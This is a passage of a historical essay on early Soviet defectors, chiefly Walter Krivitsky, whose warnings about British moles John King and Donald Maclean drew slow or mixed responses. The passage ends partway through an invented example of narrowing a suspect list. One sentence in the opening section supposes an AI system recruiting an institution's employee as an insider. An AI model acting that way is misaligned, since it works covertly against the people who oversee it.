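# Early Soviet defectors and couriers whose warnings about moles went unheeded

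## Soviet espionage in the 1930s and what a defector could know

In the 1930s and 1940s the Soviet Union ran moles inside the British and American governments, secret agents who held trusted posts in the institutions they spied on. They included diplomats, economists and cipher clerks, and they passed official papers to Soviet intelligence, in several cases for years. Between 1939 and 1945 three people who had broken with Soviet intelligence told British or American officials about moles. Walter Krivitsky had been an intelligence officer. Whittaker Chambers and Elizabeth Bentley were American couriers who had carried material and instructions between agents and the officers in charge of them. Britain arrested John King, one of the agents these three exposed, within weeks, but officials took years to act against most of the others.

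All three were defectors, people who leave an intelligence service or its network and tell the other side what they know. Their cases offer unusually full evidence of how quickly an institution acts on a report that one of its own people is working for someone else. They are also distantly relevant to how an institution might respond to a report that an AI system had recruited one of its employees. What the three could report depended first on where in the network they had worked.

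### How a network fitted together

An agent in a ministry removed or copied papers and gave them to a courier, who took them to a handler, the intelligence officer who directed the agent. The handler reported to headquarters in Moscow and passed its orders and questions back to the agent. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a collection of declassified documents named after the American programme to decrypt Soviet cables, describes a wartime operation in the United States that ran through only a handful of professional officers. These officers sent urgent messages as enciphered commercial telegrams and put bulky documents in the diplomatic pouch.

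Handlers worked under two kinds of cover. A "legal" officer had an official Soviet job, for example at the embassy, the news agency Tass or Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. An "illegal" lived abroad under a false identity and had no visible tie to any Soviet office. Riehle explains in *The History and Continuing Relevance of Soviet Bloc Illegal Intelligence Operatives* that the term arose because such people were in effect illegal immigrants, and that they mattered most in the 1920s, before other countries recognised the Soviet government and let it open embassies.

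Krivitsky described this double structure in March 1939 to Loy Henderson of the State Department's Division of European Affairs. According to Henderson's memorandum, which Benson and Warner reprint, somebody at the embassy with a low diplomatic rank or none ran one branch of the Soviet secret police in America. That branch had outposts in Amtorg, the travel agency Intourist and the consulates. The chief of the other branch lived in New York, reported directly to Moscow and probably had many American citizens among his agents. The two branches had some contact but worked independently. The memorandum does not name either chief.

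This separation was meant to limit the damage from any one arrest or betrayal. Intelligence officers call the principle compartmentation, meaning that each person learns only what the work requires. *Blueprint for Espionage*, a text from the memoir of Alexander Foote, an Englishman who had served a Soviet network in Switzerland, explains how this applied to a recruit from a local Communist Party. The recruit broke off contact with the Party's own information network and from then on gave his material only to a "cut-out", an intermediary between him and the officer. Foote adds that the service preferred to recruit people young and let them work their way up, even if it had to wait a long time for anything useful. If a warning about a junior official is not investigated, he may therefore have much more to give away once he has been promoted.

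Compartmentation could protect an officer's identity very well. Iskhak Akhmerov, an illegal who handled high-level sources in the American government during the war, used Bentley as a contact point with other agents. Riehle (2026), in *The Soviet intelligence illegals program in the face of counterintelligence pressure*, finds that she knew neither his name nor his address. When she went to the FBI, his superiors recalled him anyway, in December 1945, so her defection deprived the Soviet service of an experienced officer whom she could not have identified.

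In the United States, though, the rules had large gaps. The American Communist Party had between 50,000 and 75,000 members before the war, by an estimate that Benson and Warner cite, and some of its officers were Soviet agents. Jacob Golos, Bentley's lover and her superior in the network, ran a Soviet-sponsored travel business and allegedly sat on one of the Party's central bodies. People who had met as Party members knew one another before any officer could keep them apart. By the later part of the war, when the Soviet services tried to take direct control of agents they had run jointly with the Party, Bentley and others had learned far more about the network than their work required. The defectors who gave American officials the longest lists of names could do so partly because of this poor security.

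### What each position let a person report

A courier has met the agents in person, can describe their homes and habits, and often knows their real names. But her job is to pass on their papers, so unless she has deliberately kept some, she has nothing to show an investigator. Her accusation is then the word of a self-confessed former spy against that of a respected official, and a prosecutor will want independent evidence.

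An officer who served in another country, or who passed through headquarters, may know a good deal about what leaked and little about who leaked it. CIA's *Soviet Intelligence Communications*, drawing on the cipher clerk Igor Gouzenko's account, explains that headquarters filed every message to and from an officer abroad in that officer's dossier. Somebody in Moscow who saw a network's product could learn exactly which British or American documents had leaked and still know the source only by a cover name or a scrap of office gossip about his background. In Moscow, Krivitsky had seen documents from one of the agents he described to the British, but he did not know who the man was. A service that receives such a warning has to work out who had access to the papers at the time, compare the candidates with the biographical details, and allow for the chance that some of those details are wrong.

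The handler knows the most, including the agents' identities, their material and Moscow's instructions, but only for his own network. The agent may know only his own courier or handler. A clerk could add documentary evidence. Gouzenko, who defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa in September 1945, had never run an agent, but he brought out messages that identified Soviet sources, which gave him some of the corroboration that a courier lacks.

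No defector could warn about some Soviet agents, because no defector knew of them. George Koval, an illegal who entered the United States in 1940, joined the American army and worked at Oak Ridge, one of the sites of the atomic bomb project. He left in 1948, and Riehle found that the FBI did not know of him until 1955.

A defector's knowledge also starts to go out of date the day he leaves. His former service usually knows he has gone, can work out what he knew, and can move or silence the people he might name. Questioning him soon after he defects is therefore much more useful than asking the same questions two years later. Systematic debriefing is routine now, but neither country had an established practice of it in 1939.

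### Two services and the purges

Two Soviet organisations ran these networks. The NKVD was the state security service, a secret police force with a foreign intelligence arm. It changed its name many times and eventually became the KGB. The GRU was the intelligence directorate of the Red Army's general staff, and Western files from the 1930s often call it the Fourth Department. The Comintern, the Moscow-based body that supervised the world's Communist parties, also had its own clandestine apparatus. British officials knew the outline of this structure. Zidaru's *Organization and methods of the O.G.P.U* reproduces a report that the MI5 officer Oswald Harker received in March 1933 on how the Comintern, the security police and the Fourth Department were related.

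The division between the GRU and the NKVD limited what any one defector could say, since an officer of one service was not supposed to know the other's agents. Krivitsky had made his career mainly in military intelligence and Chambers had worked for the GRU, while Bentley worked for the NKVD. In the United States the GRU was at first the busier of the two. According to Benson and Warner, its New York station sent Moscow three times as many telegrams as the NKVD's station in 1940, and the ratio reversed in 1941. Later in the war the NKVD took over networks that the GRU and the Comintern had built, so defectors from different services could sometimes report on the same people.

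Stalin's Great Purge drove experienced officers to defect. In 1937 and 1938 the NKVD, under Nikolai Yezhov, arrested and shot a large part of the Soviet elite, including its own staff. Alexander Orlov, an NKVD officer who defected in 1938, claimed that more than 3,000 of the service's officers were shot in 1937 alone. His figure is hard to check, but the purge certainly depleted both services badly. For an officer abroad, the danger usually came as an order to travel. Colleagues who obeyed such orders disappeared, but refusing to go made an officer a traitor.

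Ignace Reiss, who had worked for both services in Europe, was the first to break with Moscow. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Attorney General Harlan Stone's Reforms*, part of an official American history, dates his letter of protest to the Soviet Party's Central Committee to 17 July 1937. Soviet agents shot him near Lausanne on 4 September. Krivitsky, his close friend, defected in October. Orlov was in Spain in July 1938 when he received an abrupt order to go to Paris. He collected his family, got help from the Canadians and entered the United States in August.

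These men belonged to a small and fairly uniform group. Riehle (2020), in *Yezhovshchina-Era Defectors, 1937–1940*, counts eight intelligence officers who defected because of the purge, six of them within twelve months. Their average age was over thirty-seven, six were senior, and most had served for fifteen years or more. His Soviet Defectors Database lists 121 intelligence and security officers who defected between 1924 and 1954, so the purge accounts for only about one in fifteen, but few of the others can have had such long experience. They were awkward witnesses for the officials who met them. They had stayed loyal while Stalin took power and had left mainly because he was about to kill them, so their defection did not guarantee candour. They also feared assassins and had families to protect.

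### Who could receive a warning in 1939

Three British organisations were obvious recipients for such a report. MI5, the Security Service, dealt with espionage and subversion at home. The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) collected intelligence abroad. The Foreign Office ran the embassies, where a defector overseas was likely to turn up first, and employed many of the people a Soviet service would most want to recruit.

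At the start of 1939, MI5 had only thirty-six officers and 103 secretarial and registry staff, according to Andrew in *The inter-war years*, and its best pre-war source was a diplomat in the German embassy. These officers also had to watch the British fascist movements, so only some of the staff can have worked on Soviet espionage. The outbreak of war then overwhelmed the service. West (1999), in *Incompetence or worse?*, mentions an internal report of 1940 according to which administrative incompetence had put MI5 in danger of total collapse.

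Coldspur's *The Chapter on Methodology* faults MI5 for spending the 1930s watching the Communist Party and being slow to grasp that Soviet officers were recruiting people directly into government. This is a little surprising, because MI5 had already found one such penetration. In the late 1920s its surveillance showed that Soviet intelligence had sources inside Special Branch, the political section of the London police. Scotland Yard dismissed two officers in 1929, but the Attorney General decided against a prosecution, perhaps because an earlier trial had revealed that Britain could read Soviet ciphers.

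The United States had no equivalent of MI5. The closest agency, the FBI, was a police force. It had behaved as a political police for years before Attorney General Harlan Stone confined it in 1924 to investigating breaches of federal law, and its director, J. Edgar Hoover, was long wary of returning to political work. In 1936 President Roosevelt asked him to resume intelligence work on Communists and fascists. By late 1938, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's history, the FBI had an index of about 2,500 names covering communism, Nazism and foreign espionage. The Attorney General wanted another $300,000 for the bureau's intelligence work, and Roosevelt approved $150,000. Army and Navy intelligence lacked trained investigators and relied on the FBI for civilian inquiries.

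The FBI had 2,432 employees in January 1940, according to the historian Beverly Gage in Smithsonian Magazine's *How World War II Helped Forge the Modern FBI*, but most of them worked on ordinary crime. Gage describes the bureau's intelligence efforts before that year as small and experimental, and quotes a later FBI report that it had taken up counterespionage "without any precedent whatsoever to follow". That inexperience showed in a German spy case of 1938. By the FBI's own account, the agent in charge told suspects after their interviews that they would have to testify before a grand jury, and most of them fled the country.

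A defector was equally likely to go to the State Department, which was less able to act on a warning. It had no security officer until leaks in 1945 forced the Secretary of State to appoint one. *Creating a Security Office* (2012), a chapter in a history of the department's security, describes staff sending classified papers around the building without envelopes. The department's Office of the Historian calls its wartime intelligence arrangements rudimentary, with Assistant Secretary Adolf Berle generally overseeing such matters alongside his other duties. The White House could order anyone to investigate but had no investigators for the purpose.

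Until the middle of 1939, it was unclear who should receive information about espionage. An informal committee of six departments acted as a clearing house, an arrangement that Attorney General Frank Murphy told the president was neither effective nor desirable. On 26 June, Roosevelt assigned all espionage investigations to the FBI and to Army and Navy intelligence, and instructed every other investigative agency to send anything relevant to the nearest FBI office immediately. The FBI Studies' *Presidential Directive Of September 6, 1939* reprints a second order, which put the FBI in charge of the work nationally. A rule therefore existed by the time war began, but it was still no one's job to find defectors and question them. Orlov had by then been in the country for a year, and Benson and Warner write that the FBI did not learn of his presence until April 1953, when *Life* magazine published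 his story.

### Response time

Four dates make these very different cases comparable. The first is the day a body able to act receives the warning. Even a detailed conversation with a journalist or friend does not count. The second is the day investigators connect the warning to a particular person. This can be the same day if a courier supplies a name, or years later if an officer supplies only a description. The third is the day the suspect loses access to secrets through dismissal, transfer, resignation or arrest. The fourth is the day of any legal action, such as an arrest or indictment.

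Response time is the interval from the first date to the third. It excludes legal action because an institution that cannot prove a crime can often still move someone away from the files. In Special Branch, for example, the officers lost their posts but never faced a court.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, which body was "able to act" is sometimes debatable. The State Department could remove one of its own officials, but after June 1939 other bodies were responsible for investigating espionage. Second, the response time ends when a suspect leaves, even if the suspect left for a better job and nobody had read the warning. A short response time can therefore be due to luck, so researchers have to establish why each suspect left.

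## 1937–1939: Krivitsky's defection and the arrest of John King

Walter Krivitsky, born Samuel Ginsberg in Austrian Galicia in 1899, had worked for the Soviet services since about 1920. By 1937 he was running military intelligence operations across western Europe from The Hague, where he posed as an antiquarian. That summer his friend Ignace Reiss wanted the two of them to break with Moscow, but Krivitsky repeatedly held back. He defected in France only in October, a month after Reiss was murdered.

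He stayed in France for about a year and survived two attempts on his life. coldspur's *Donald Maclean's Handiwork*, an essay on an intelligence-history blog, notes that he gave the French security police extensive testimony about his European network. The papers later disappeared. In November 1938 he sailed for New York with his wife.

### The American reception

Immigration officers refused to let Krivitsky in and held him on Ellis Island for several days. Spartacus Educational's *Isaac Don Levine* credits David Shub, an acquaintance in New York, with helping to get him out and introducing him to Levine, a Russian-born journalist with good contacts in the American press. Levine became his translator and ghost-writer and sold his story to the *Saturday Evening Post*, which began publishing it in April 1939. J. Edgar Hoover was furious because the first article told the public that Stalin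 was sending agents into the United States as though the FBI did not exist.

By then Krivitsky had already visited the State Department twice, in January and on 15 March. Loy Henderson's memorandum of the March visit, in the CIA's *The American Response to Soviet Espionage*, is mostly about Krivitsky's safety. On 7 March Krivitsky was in a café near Times Square when he recognised Sergei Bassoff, a Soviet secret police courier with American citizenship. Bassoff insisted on talking, and they went to a private room at an annexe of the *New York Times*. He told Krivitsky that Moscow had read everything he had written, that the friends he asked about had all been shot, and that his wife's brothers "had suffered greatly". Krivitsky asked whether he was afraid to approach him so openly, and Bassoff replied that he was perfectly safe in America.

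Henderson asked Krivitsky whether he wanted police protection, and Krivitsky answered that he did not presume to request it. His more immediate worry was his permit to stay in the country, which would expire on 31 March, just over two weeks later. Henderson then asked several questions about how the Soviet secret police organised its American work, but the memorandum records none about agents inside any government. King's name could have come up six months earlier than it did if somebody had asked, although Krivitsky might well have refused to give it to a diplomat he barely knew.

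Nobody in Washington followed the conversation with a proper debriefing. Benson and Warner write that at least three defectors then in the country, Krivitsky, Orlov and Chambers, could have given the FBI fairly current information if federal officials had questioned them in depth and protected them well. Politics made this harder. According to coldspur, the right attacked Krivitsky as a communist, the left attacked him as an enemy of Stalin, and the FBI distrusted him because he was a defector.

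The Foreign Office in London also dismissed Krivitsky. Coldspur's *Two Cambridge Spies* recounts that when the first *Post* article arrived in May 1939, officials wrote "mostly twaddle" and "Don't want the rest" on the file. Laurence Collier, who headed the department that dealt with the Soviet Union, particularly rejected the idea that Stalin wanted an understanding with Hitler. Some weeks later, the embassy in Moscow replied that the articles were probably genuine. Collier still thought Krivitsky was talking nonsense, but he agreed to ask Washington for all the articles, and they reached him in late July. MI5's specialist on Soviet espionage, Jane Sissmore, had owned copies since publication, but Collier was unaware of this. On 23 August Germany and the Soviet Union signed their non-aggression pact, which made Krivitsky look much better informed than his critics.

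### John King and Henri Pieck

John Herbert King enciphered and deciphered telegrams in the Foreign Office's Communications Department. The National Archives' *John Herbert KING, alias 'MAG'*, a summary of his MI5 file, says he joined as a temporary clerk in 1934 and went on temporary duty to the British delegation at the League of Nations in Geneva. He was about fifty, separated from his wife, and short of money. He had a son to support and an American mistress with expensive tastes, and his job had no pension.

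Soviet intelligence was looking for clerks like him. Its man in Geneva was Henri Pieck, a Dutch artist and committed communist with good English and many friends. Pieck first befriended another cipher clerk, Raymond Oake, who introduced him to King. According to Gary Kern's biography of Krivitsky, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *John Herbert King*, Pieck and his wife took King and his mistress on a paid holiday to Spain, gave him a taste for a life he could not afford, and made the offer in London in March 1935. Pieck told him that the information was for a Dutch bank that wanted a commercial advantage. King took the money, though it is hard to say how long he believed this story.

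For the first year or so, King left a package after work at a studio at 34 Buckingham Gate, a short distance from the Foreign Office, and collected it on his way in the next morning. Pieck photographed the contents overnight, travelling from the Netherlands fifteen times in 1935 alone. He withdrew in 1936 because of security worries, and an illegal named Theodore Maly became King's handler. King went on supplying telegrams until Moscow recalled Maly in June 1937. Maly was executed at the end of that year, and King seems to have heard nothing more from the Soviet service.

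Pieck had worked for Krivitsky in The Hague, which is probably how Krivitsky learned King's name. Krivitsky could describe a second agent in the Foreign Office only vaguely.

### From Levine to MI5

Krivitsky told Levine about the two agents in confidence. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war on Germany, Levine went to the British embassy in Washington and repeated what he had heard. The evening before, he had taken Whittaker Chambers to see Adolf Berle at the State Department for a similar purpose. Krivitsky apparently did not know that Levine had talked to the British, and may still not have known when he met MI5 the following January.

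Victor Mallet, the embassy's chargé d'affaires, immediately informed Sir Alexander Cadogan, the most senior official at the Foreign Office. Cadogan gave the matter to Gladwyn Jebb, who handled liaison with the intelligence services, and it reached MI5 on 4 September. The message was that King, in the Communications Department, was "selling everything to Moscow". Nobody in London knew that this information was more than two years out of date.

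Levine later told the story differently. In a November 1948 magazine article, he wrote that he had dealt only with the ambassador, Lord Lothian, and had met Mallet a couple of weeks afterwards, once London had confirmed that King was a spy. The cables show that Mallet handled the matter from the start, and coldspur suspects that Levine was exaggerating his own role. The following month Levine also gave Chambers some of the credit and said that the British had executed their spy, according to Gisborne Herald's *RUSSIAN SPY IN CABINET CODE ROOM SHOT IN 1939* (1948). He repeated the execution story to a Senate subcommittee in 1956. The Foreign Office first denied that the spy had existed. The Press' *SPY IN FOREIGN OFFICE* (1956) reported that it then admitted the case and said that King was alive and had left prison soon after the war.

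Levine was wrong about how the case ended and probably about whom he met, but he was right about the surname and the department, the two facts that mattered to MI5 in September 1939. Other details became garbled as they passed through intermediaries. Mallet's one surviving memorandum to Jebb describes a Scotsman of very good family who was also a well-known painter and had helped to supply arms to Spain. This seems to confuse the second Foreign Office agent with Pieck, who was a painter and had tried to buy arms for the Spanish Republic. Somebody also took the initial "K", which stood for Krivitsky, to mean King.

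### Arrest, confession and sentence

The fullest early account is a report of 30 October 1939 by Valentine Vivian, head of counter-espionage at SIS. After the tip arrived, King's superiors sent him on leave until 25 September while investigators watched him. They could do this without alarming him because he was supposedly exhausted from overwork.

On 15 September Conrad Parlanti, Pieck's former business partner, reported his suspicions and described a man like King who had given Pieck information. Parlanti had rented the Buckingham Gate studio believing Pieck needed it for interior decorating. His statement gave MI5 some corroboration that did not depend on Krivitsky's word. Investigators badly needed it, because Vivian called Krivitsky "a person of very doubtful genuineness" and considered King's record, on the surface, impeccable.

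According to Vivian's timetable, Oake was questioned on 25 September and King on the 26th. King then made the mistake of visiting his mistress, and the police charged him the same day. At first he admitted nothing. Cadogan wrote in his diary on 26 September that he had no doubt of King's guilt, "but there is no absolute proof". King confessed under further questioning, apparently soon afterwards. On 18 October a judge at the Old Bailey sentenced him in secret to ten years in prison. King later said that he had pleaded guilty and that the trial had taken a few minutes.

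This chronology conflicts with an unpublished entry in Cadogan's diary for 15 September, according to which King's interrogation was already under way, eleven days before Vivian's date. coldspur wonders whether the Foreign Office ran its own inquiry without telling MI5 or SIS. The first volume of King's MI5 file might have settled the point, but it no longer exists. According to notes in related files, it was lost to a fire or enemy action. The writer Richard Deacon told a more dramatic story, in which the police caught King on his way to a tea-shop with a top-secret message for his Russian contact. This is hard to believe, because King had been on leave for three weeks and his handler had left the country in 1937.

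The response time can still be estimated fairly closely. The embassy received the warning on 3 September. Kern says King's leave lasted two weeks, so if it ended on 25 September, it began around the 11th, and King lost access to secrets about eight days after the warning. If his superiors sent him home as soon as the tip arrived, as Vivian's wording suggests, he lost access within a day or two. Even counted to the charge on 26 September, the response took twenty-three days. King was sentenced forty-five days after Levine's visit.

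### The missed Dutch lead

These figures make the British services look better than they should, because the services had heard about Pieck's operation long before from Jack Hooper, a British-Dutch former SIS man in the Netherlands. By January 1936, according to coldspur, Hooper knew about the Buckingham Gate studio from Parlanti. Pieck later told him more about what went on there. SIS did little with this information. Vivian admitted in his 1939 report that the service had treated Hooper "with coldness, even derision", and that his information had been forgotten until Parlanti appeared.

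It is unclear when Hooper first reported all this, but SIS had the essentials by 25 March 1938, when Vivian wrote to Sissmore that Pieck had made contacts in the Foreign Office, regularly borrowed documents from them and photographed these with a Leica in or near Buckingham Gate. MI5 and SIS also knew that Pieck had met Foreign Office clerks in Geneva, and they could have found out who had served there. According to coldspur, they interviewed no suspects and nobody tightened security at the Foreign Office. When Sissmore asked Special Branch about Pieck that September, she got the sequence wrong and wrote that he had taken over from Maly. Special Branch replied that Pieck had returned to England twice in late 1937, visits that MI5 had not noticed.

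Hooper was an awkward informant. Andrew (2017) says in *Security Service file release November 2017* that he worked at various times for SIS, the NKVD, German military intelligence and MI5. But MI5 learned of his German connection only after the war, so that connection cannot explain why SIS ignored him in the 1930s. A simpler explanation is that SIS had already let him go and stopped listening to him. The muddled dates and unanswered questions in the correspondence look more like carelessness than an attempt to hide something worse, as coldspur suspects.

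King lost his access more than seventeen months after Vivian's letter and over three and a half years after January 1936. The earlier date matters more for assessing the damage, because King kept supplying telegrams until June 1937. A quick inquiry in early 1936 could have cut off well over a year of Foreign Office traffic.

### Why Krivitsky's tip worked

Krivitsky's information pointed to a specific employee in the Communications Department, whereas Hooper's had led to a studio and a Dutchman. The department was small and had one employee named King, so investigators identified their suspect almost as soon as they read the message. Because King was a temporary clerk with no powerful friends, the Foreign Office risked very little by sending him on leave, even if the accusation turned out to be false.

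The war also helped. The Soviet Union had been on friendly terms with Germany since August, so a leak to Moscow might now reach Berlin, which made finding a spy in the cipher room urgent. Wartime regulations also let the government try King in secret, without embarrassing itself or revealing its sources. His confession removed the difficulty that had worried Cadogan. Without the confession, the Foreign Office could still have dismissed King, but a conviction would have been doubtful.

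Vivian suspected that King had not been alone, but no other clerk in the department confessed, and he could not find enough evidence to prosecute anyone else. The Foreign Office dismissed two officials for "irregularities", and Lord Halifax, the Foreign Secretary, ordered the rest of the department moved to other jobs and replaced. This was drastic and must have been unfair to the innocent, but it removed any remaining spy from cipher work without anyone having to prove who he was.

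The arrest probably saved few secrets, because King had been idle for more than two years by the time Levine went to the embassy. The summary of King's MI5 file dates his spying to between 1935 and 1937, although some writers have credited him with leaks as late as 1939. Kern points out that the Soviet service could have reactivated him at any time, and that Krivitsky could not have known whether it had. Levine could not name the second agent, who was still in the diplomatic service.

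## 1940: Krivitsky's clues to Donald Maclean

After King's conviction, MI5 and SIS arranged to bring Krivitsky to London and question him themselves. Kevin Quinlan writes in *Defection and Debriefing (II)* (2023) that one of their main purposes was to identify the second agent in the Foreign Office. That agent was Donald Maclean, a young diplomat then at the embassy in Paris, who kept his access to secrets until 1951. Krivitsky did not know Maclean's name but told the British a good deal about him, and historians still argue about whether this should have been enough to identify him.

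### Four weeks of questions

Krivitsky arrived in London on 19 January 1940 under the name Walter Thomas. Valentine Vivian of SIS and Oswald Harker of MI5 conducted his first interview. According to Harker's notes, which Spartacus Educational quotes, Krivitsky got down to facts only "after a good deal of beating about the bush". He had reasons to be careful. Levine had told the British that Krivitsky was nervous because he had visited the country once before, probably on a false passport, and according to coldspur, he may have feared arrest. He had also survived two attempts on his life, and his wife and young son were across the Atlantic.

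Jane Archer, who had been Jane Sissmore until she married the day before war was declared, did most of the detailed questioning. According to Spartacus Educational's *Jane Archer*, she joined MI5 as a clerk in 1916, qualified as a barrister in her spare time, became MI5's first female officer and took over its work on Soviet espionage in 1929. She questioned Krivitsky over about four weeks and sent Vivian a summary each day. MI5 had never before been able to interrogate a former Soviet intelligence officer. In *Defection and Debriefing (I)* (2023), Quinlan contrasts the careful planning in London with Krivitsky's reception in America, where the FBI did not recognise his value until after his death.

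Krivitsky apparently still did not know that Levine had visited the embassy, so the British could tell him that King was already in prison and let him believe they had caught King on their own. If he thought they knew more than they did, he had less reason to hold back.

Krivitsky talked readily about methods. Soviet intelligence liked "to grow up agents from the inside", he said, and would wait ten or fifteen years for results. It sometimes paid a promising young man's university expenses in the hope that he would become a diplomat. Krivitsky also named Pieck and Brian Goold-Verschoyle, a courier who had collected King's packages and taken them to Theodore Maly. Maly telegraphed urgent material to Moscow through the embassy, and the rest went to a photographer called Wolf Levit.

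Archer checked what she could against MI5's files, and her checks on Arnold Deutsch went well. Krivitsky called him Alfred and described him as an Austrian illegal with a doctorate in chemistry who had come to Britain in 1933 or 1934, and whom Maly found "bumptious". Deutsch had apparently travelled on his own papers, so MI5 could look him up in the police files, and Archer established that his first name was really Arnold. She then searched for his codename, Stefan. The files contained corroboration in a record of a telephone conversation, made years before Krivitsky reached London. The conversation was between an unidentified Stefan and a Second Secretary at the Soviet embassy, who was also the senior Soviet intelligence officer there.

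He was much less helpful about agents who might still be working. According to coldspur, this was because he was still a communist, though no longer a Stalinist, and was willing to sacrifice King, who had spied for money, but not a believer. Pieck was a believer too, but Krivitsky disliked him and probably thought he had retired. In *Another Victim?*, a Washington Examiner review of Gary Kern's biography of Krivitsky, the historian Harvey Klehr points out that defectors of this period often felt loyal to old comrades. They also had a reason to ration what they remembered, since they had little else to sell. Archer could not easily tell whether a vague answer meant that Krivitsky was protecting somebody or simply did not know.

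### The "Imperial Council" source

Krivitsky knew this agent mainly through the documents he supplied, which Krivitsky had seen in Moscow three times in 1936 and 1937. On the last occasion Abram Slutsky, the head of the NKVD's foreign department, handed him the latest book of extracts from a source that Krivitsky called the "Imperial Council". The papers came from the Committee of Imperial Defence, the body in which British ministers and service chiefs planned for war. *A spy in the Kremlin* (2013), a blog post about the interrogation reports, adds that one paper contained information from a Politburo meeting, which implied that Britain had an informant near the top of the Soviet government. Slutsky took an interest in this paper, which may be why Krivitsky remembered it so well.

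In early February Archer tested Krivitsky's memory with real documents, according to her report to Vivian, which coldspur quotes. She first showed him the photographed cover and some pages of a Committee of Imperial Defence paper. He said he had seen that cover several times in Moscow, in white on black, like a photographic negative, but he did not recognise the text about the Soviet Union. Then she showed him part of a secret SIS paper dated 25 February 1937. He read a few lines and said, "this is the document".

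This was probably the most valuable part of the debriefing, because SIS knew where it had sent the paper. An MI5 minute of 1951 gives its title as "Soviet Foreign Policy During 1936" and lists the recipients as the Northern Department of the Foreign Office, a Mr Leigh there, sections of military intelligence, the Admiralty and MI5. Krivitsky had left Moscow for the last time on 22 May 1937, so the paper must have leaked within three months. Investigators could have asked who had handled each copy in that time.

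They might still have missed Maclean, because his department, the Western Department, was not on the list. But coldspur describes security there as notoriously lax and says that Maclean helped himself to telegrams and SIS reports. An inquiry would have had to include people who could borrow a copy as well as the official recipients.

Krivitsky also described the man, who in the usual version was a Scotsman of good family, educated at Eton and Oxford, and an idealist who took no money. Krivitsky believed that Deutsch had run him first, then Maly. Maly had taken charge of the Soviet illegals in England in April 1936 and soon decided that Maclean produced so much material that he needed his own handler. Moscow chose one, but the man fell out of favour and never arrived, so Maly had to keep running Maclean. By 1940 Maly was dead and Deutsch had left Britain, so MI5 could not follow or question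 either of them there.

The table compares the clues with what is now known about Maclean.

| Clue | Verdict for Maclean | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in the Foreign Office | Right | He joined in 1935. |
| Scotsman of good family | Right | He was born in London to a Scottish family, and his father, Sir Donald Maclean, had been a cabinet minister. |
| Eton and Oxford | Wrong | He went to Gresham's School and Cambridge. |
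| Unpaid idealist | Right | He spied out of communist conviction. |
| Supplied Committee of Imperial Defence papers | Right | Soviet files credit him with them, including minutes from December 1936. |
| Supplied the SIS paper of February 1937 | Uncertain | His department was not on the distribution list. |
| Run by Deutsch, then Maly | Right | Alexander Orlov had also handled him until October 1935. |
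| Stepson of a senior official | Wrong, if it was a clue at all | He was nobody's stepson, and an interrogator suggested the word. |

Around 4 February, somebody asked Krivitsky whether the agent might be the stepson of a highly placed official. Archer wrote that the word "stepson" "certainly aroused some memories", but Krivitsky seems to have added nothing definite. One of Maclean's Soviet cover names meant "orphan", and his father had died in 1932. coldspur wonders whether Krivitsky had confused orphans, sons and stepsons, which is plausible but impossible to check. Suggesting an answer to a witness in this way is risky because he may later remember it as his own knowledge.

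### Cairncross and the journalist in Spain

Krivitsky may have combined details about two men. John Cairncross, another Scot, spied in the Foreign Office at almost the same time as Maclean. A University of Warwick timeline dates his arrival there to 1936, a year after Maclean's, and Maly had recruited him by April 1937. Krivitsky could have heard about the new recruit during his last weeks in Moscow, but he probably saw little of Cairncross's work, and Cairncross cannot have supplied the papers that Krivitsky saw in 1936.

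The mistaken details in the description do not fit Cairncross either. He was an ironmonger's son, hardly from a "good family" in Krivitsky's sense, and had studied in Glasgow and Paris before Cambridge. Neither he nor Maclean went to Eton or Oxford. Guy Burgess, another of the Cambridge recruits, did go to Eton, so Krivitsky may have attached gossip about one young Englishman to another. Krivitsky had met Deutsch in Paris in June 1936 and had the authority to look into Maly's organisation, so he had many chances to hear such gossip. The documents fit Maclean best, but the biography may well be a composite.

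Krivitsky hinted at another leak. He told Archer that Moscow took great interest in Sir Robert Vansittart, the most senior official at the Foreign Office until 1938, but that the information about him did not come from the "Imperial Council" source. coldspur suggests that Cairncross may have supplied it. King is at least as likely, because he had been copying Foreign Office telegrams since 1935.

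Another clue concerned a different man. According to the debriefing, which The Independent quotes, Stalin ordered the assassination of General Franco early in 1937, and Maly, under his alias Hardt, had to find an Englishman to do it. He sent to Spain "a journalist of good family, an idealist and a fanatical anti-Nazi". Moscow then recalled Maly, and the plan was never carried out. Spartacus Educational adds that the journalist was a friend of the agent in the Foreign Office.

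This clue fits Kim Philby, who had known Maclean at Cambridge and reported the Spanish war for *The Times* from Franco's side. In some ways it was a better clue than the description of Maclean, which got his education wrong. Many British journalists went to Spain, but far fewer worked in Nationalist territory, where an assassin would have to be to get near Franco. SIS could have listed them quickly but did not, and it hired Philby that summer.

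### Capes and artistic circles

Some of the most vivid details about the "Imperial Council" source are missing from Archer's report, though later writers have often assumed that Krivitsky gave them to her. The best known is Andrew Boyle's claim in *The Climate of Treason* (1979) that the spy occasionally wore a cape. Boyle also wrote that the spy dabbled in artistic circles, and cited FBI and CIA files, although the CIA did not exist until 1947. Robert Cecil repeated the claim about the cape in 1988 and credited the FBI. Roland Philipps gave an exact FBI file number in 2018, but coldspur found that this record apparently concerned a different Soviet case. Philipps told coldspur that he had relied on Cecil and guessed.

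The cape detail dates back at least to a February 1966 *Washington Post* article by Flora Lewis, which describes a dashing Scotsman who smoked a pipe and sometimes wore a cape. Lewis gave no source. Maclean did own a silk-lined opera cloak, so the detail is accurate in a sense, but by 1966 he had been famous for fifteen years and anybody could have added it to the story. It therefore cannot show what investigators might have done with such a clue before he was exposed.

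In November 1948, more than two years before Maclean fled, Levine wrote that the second agent was of Scottish origin and had an artistic background. The artistic detail therefore cannot be hindsight, but it may come from the confusion with Pieck, the painter, that had already entered the embassy's message in 1939. Levine also claimed in his 1973 memoir that Krivitsky could describe the man's appearance, though Krivitsky never told his interrogators this. If Levine was right, showing Krivitsky photographs of the younger diplomats might have identified the agent.

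### Illustration: narrowing a list of officials

The following example uses invented officials and numbers to show how much the treatment of a wrong clue can matter. The only historical detail is the writer Verne Newton's estimate, cited by Spartacus Educational, that six to eight graduates passed the Foreign Office entrance examination each year. At seven a year, six years of recruits make a list of 42 names.

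Suppose investigators first rule out anyone who doesn't match every clue. Six of the 42 are Scots, and three of those had access to the leaked papers. Only one of the three, Official B, went to Eton and Oxford. The investigators look into his past, find no trace of communism and close the case. Official A, the real spy, is also one of the three, but he went to Cambridge, so they rule him out without checking his politics.

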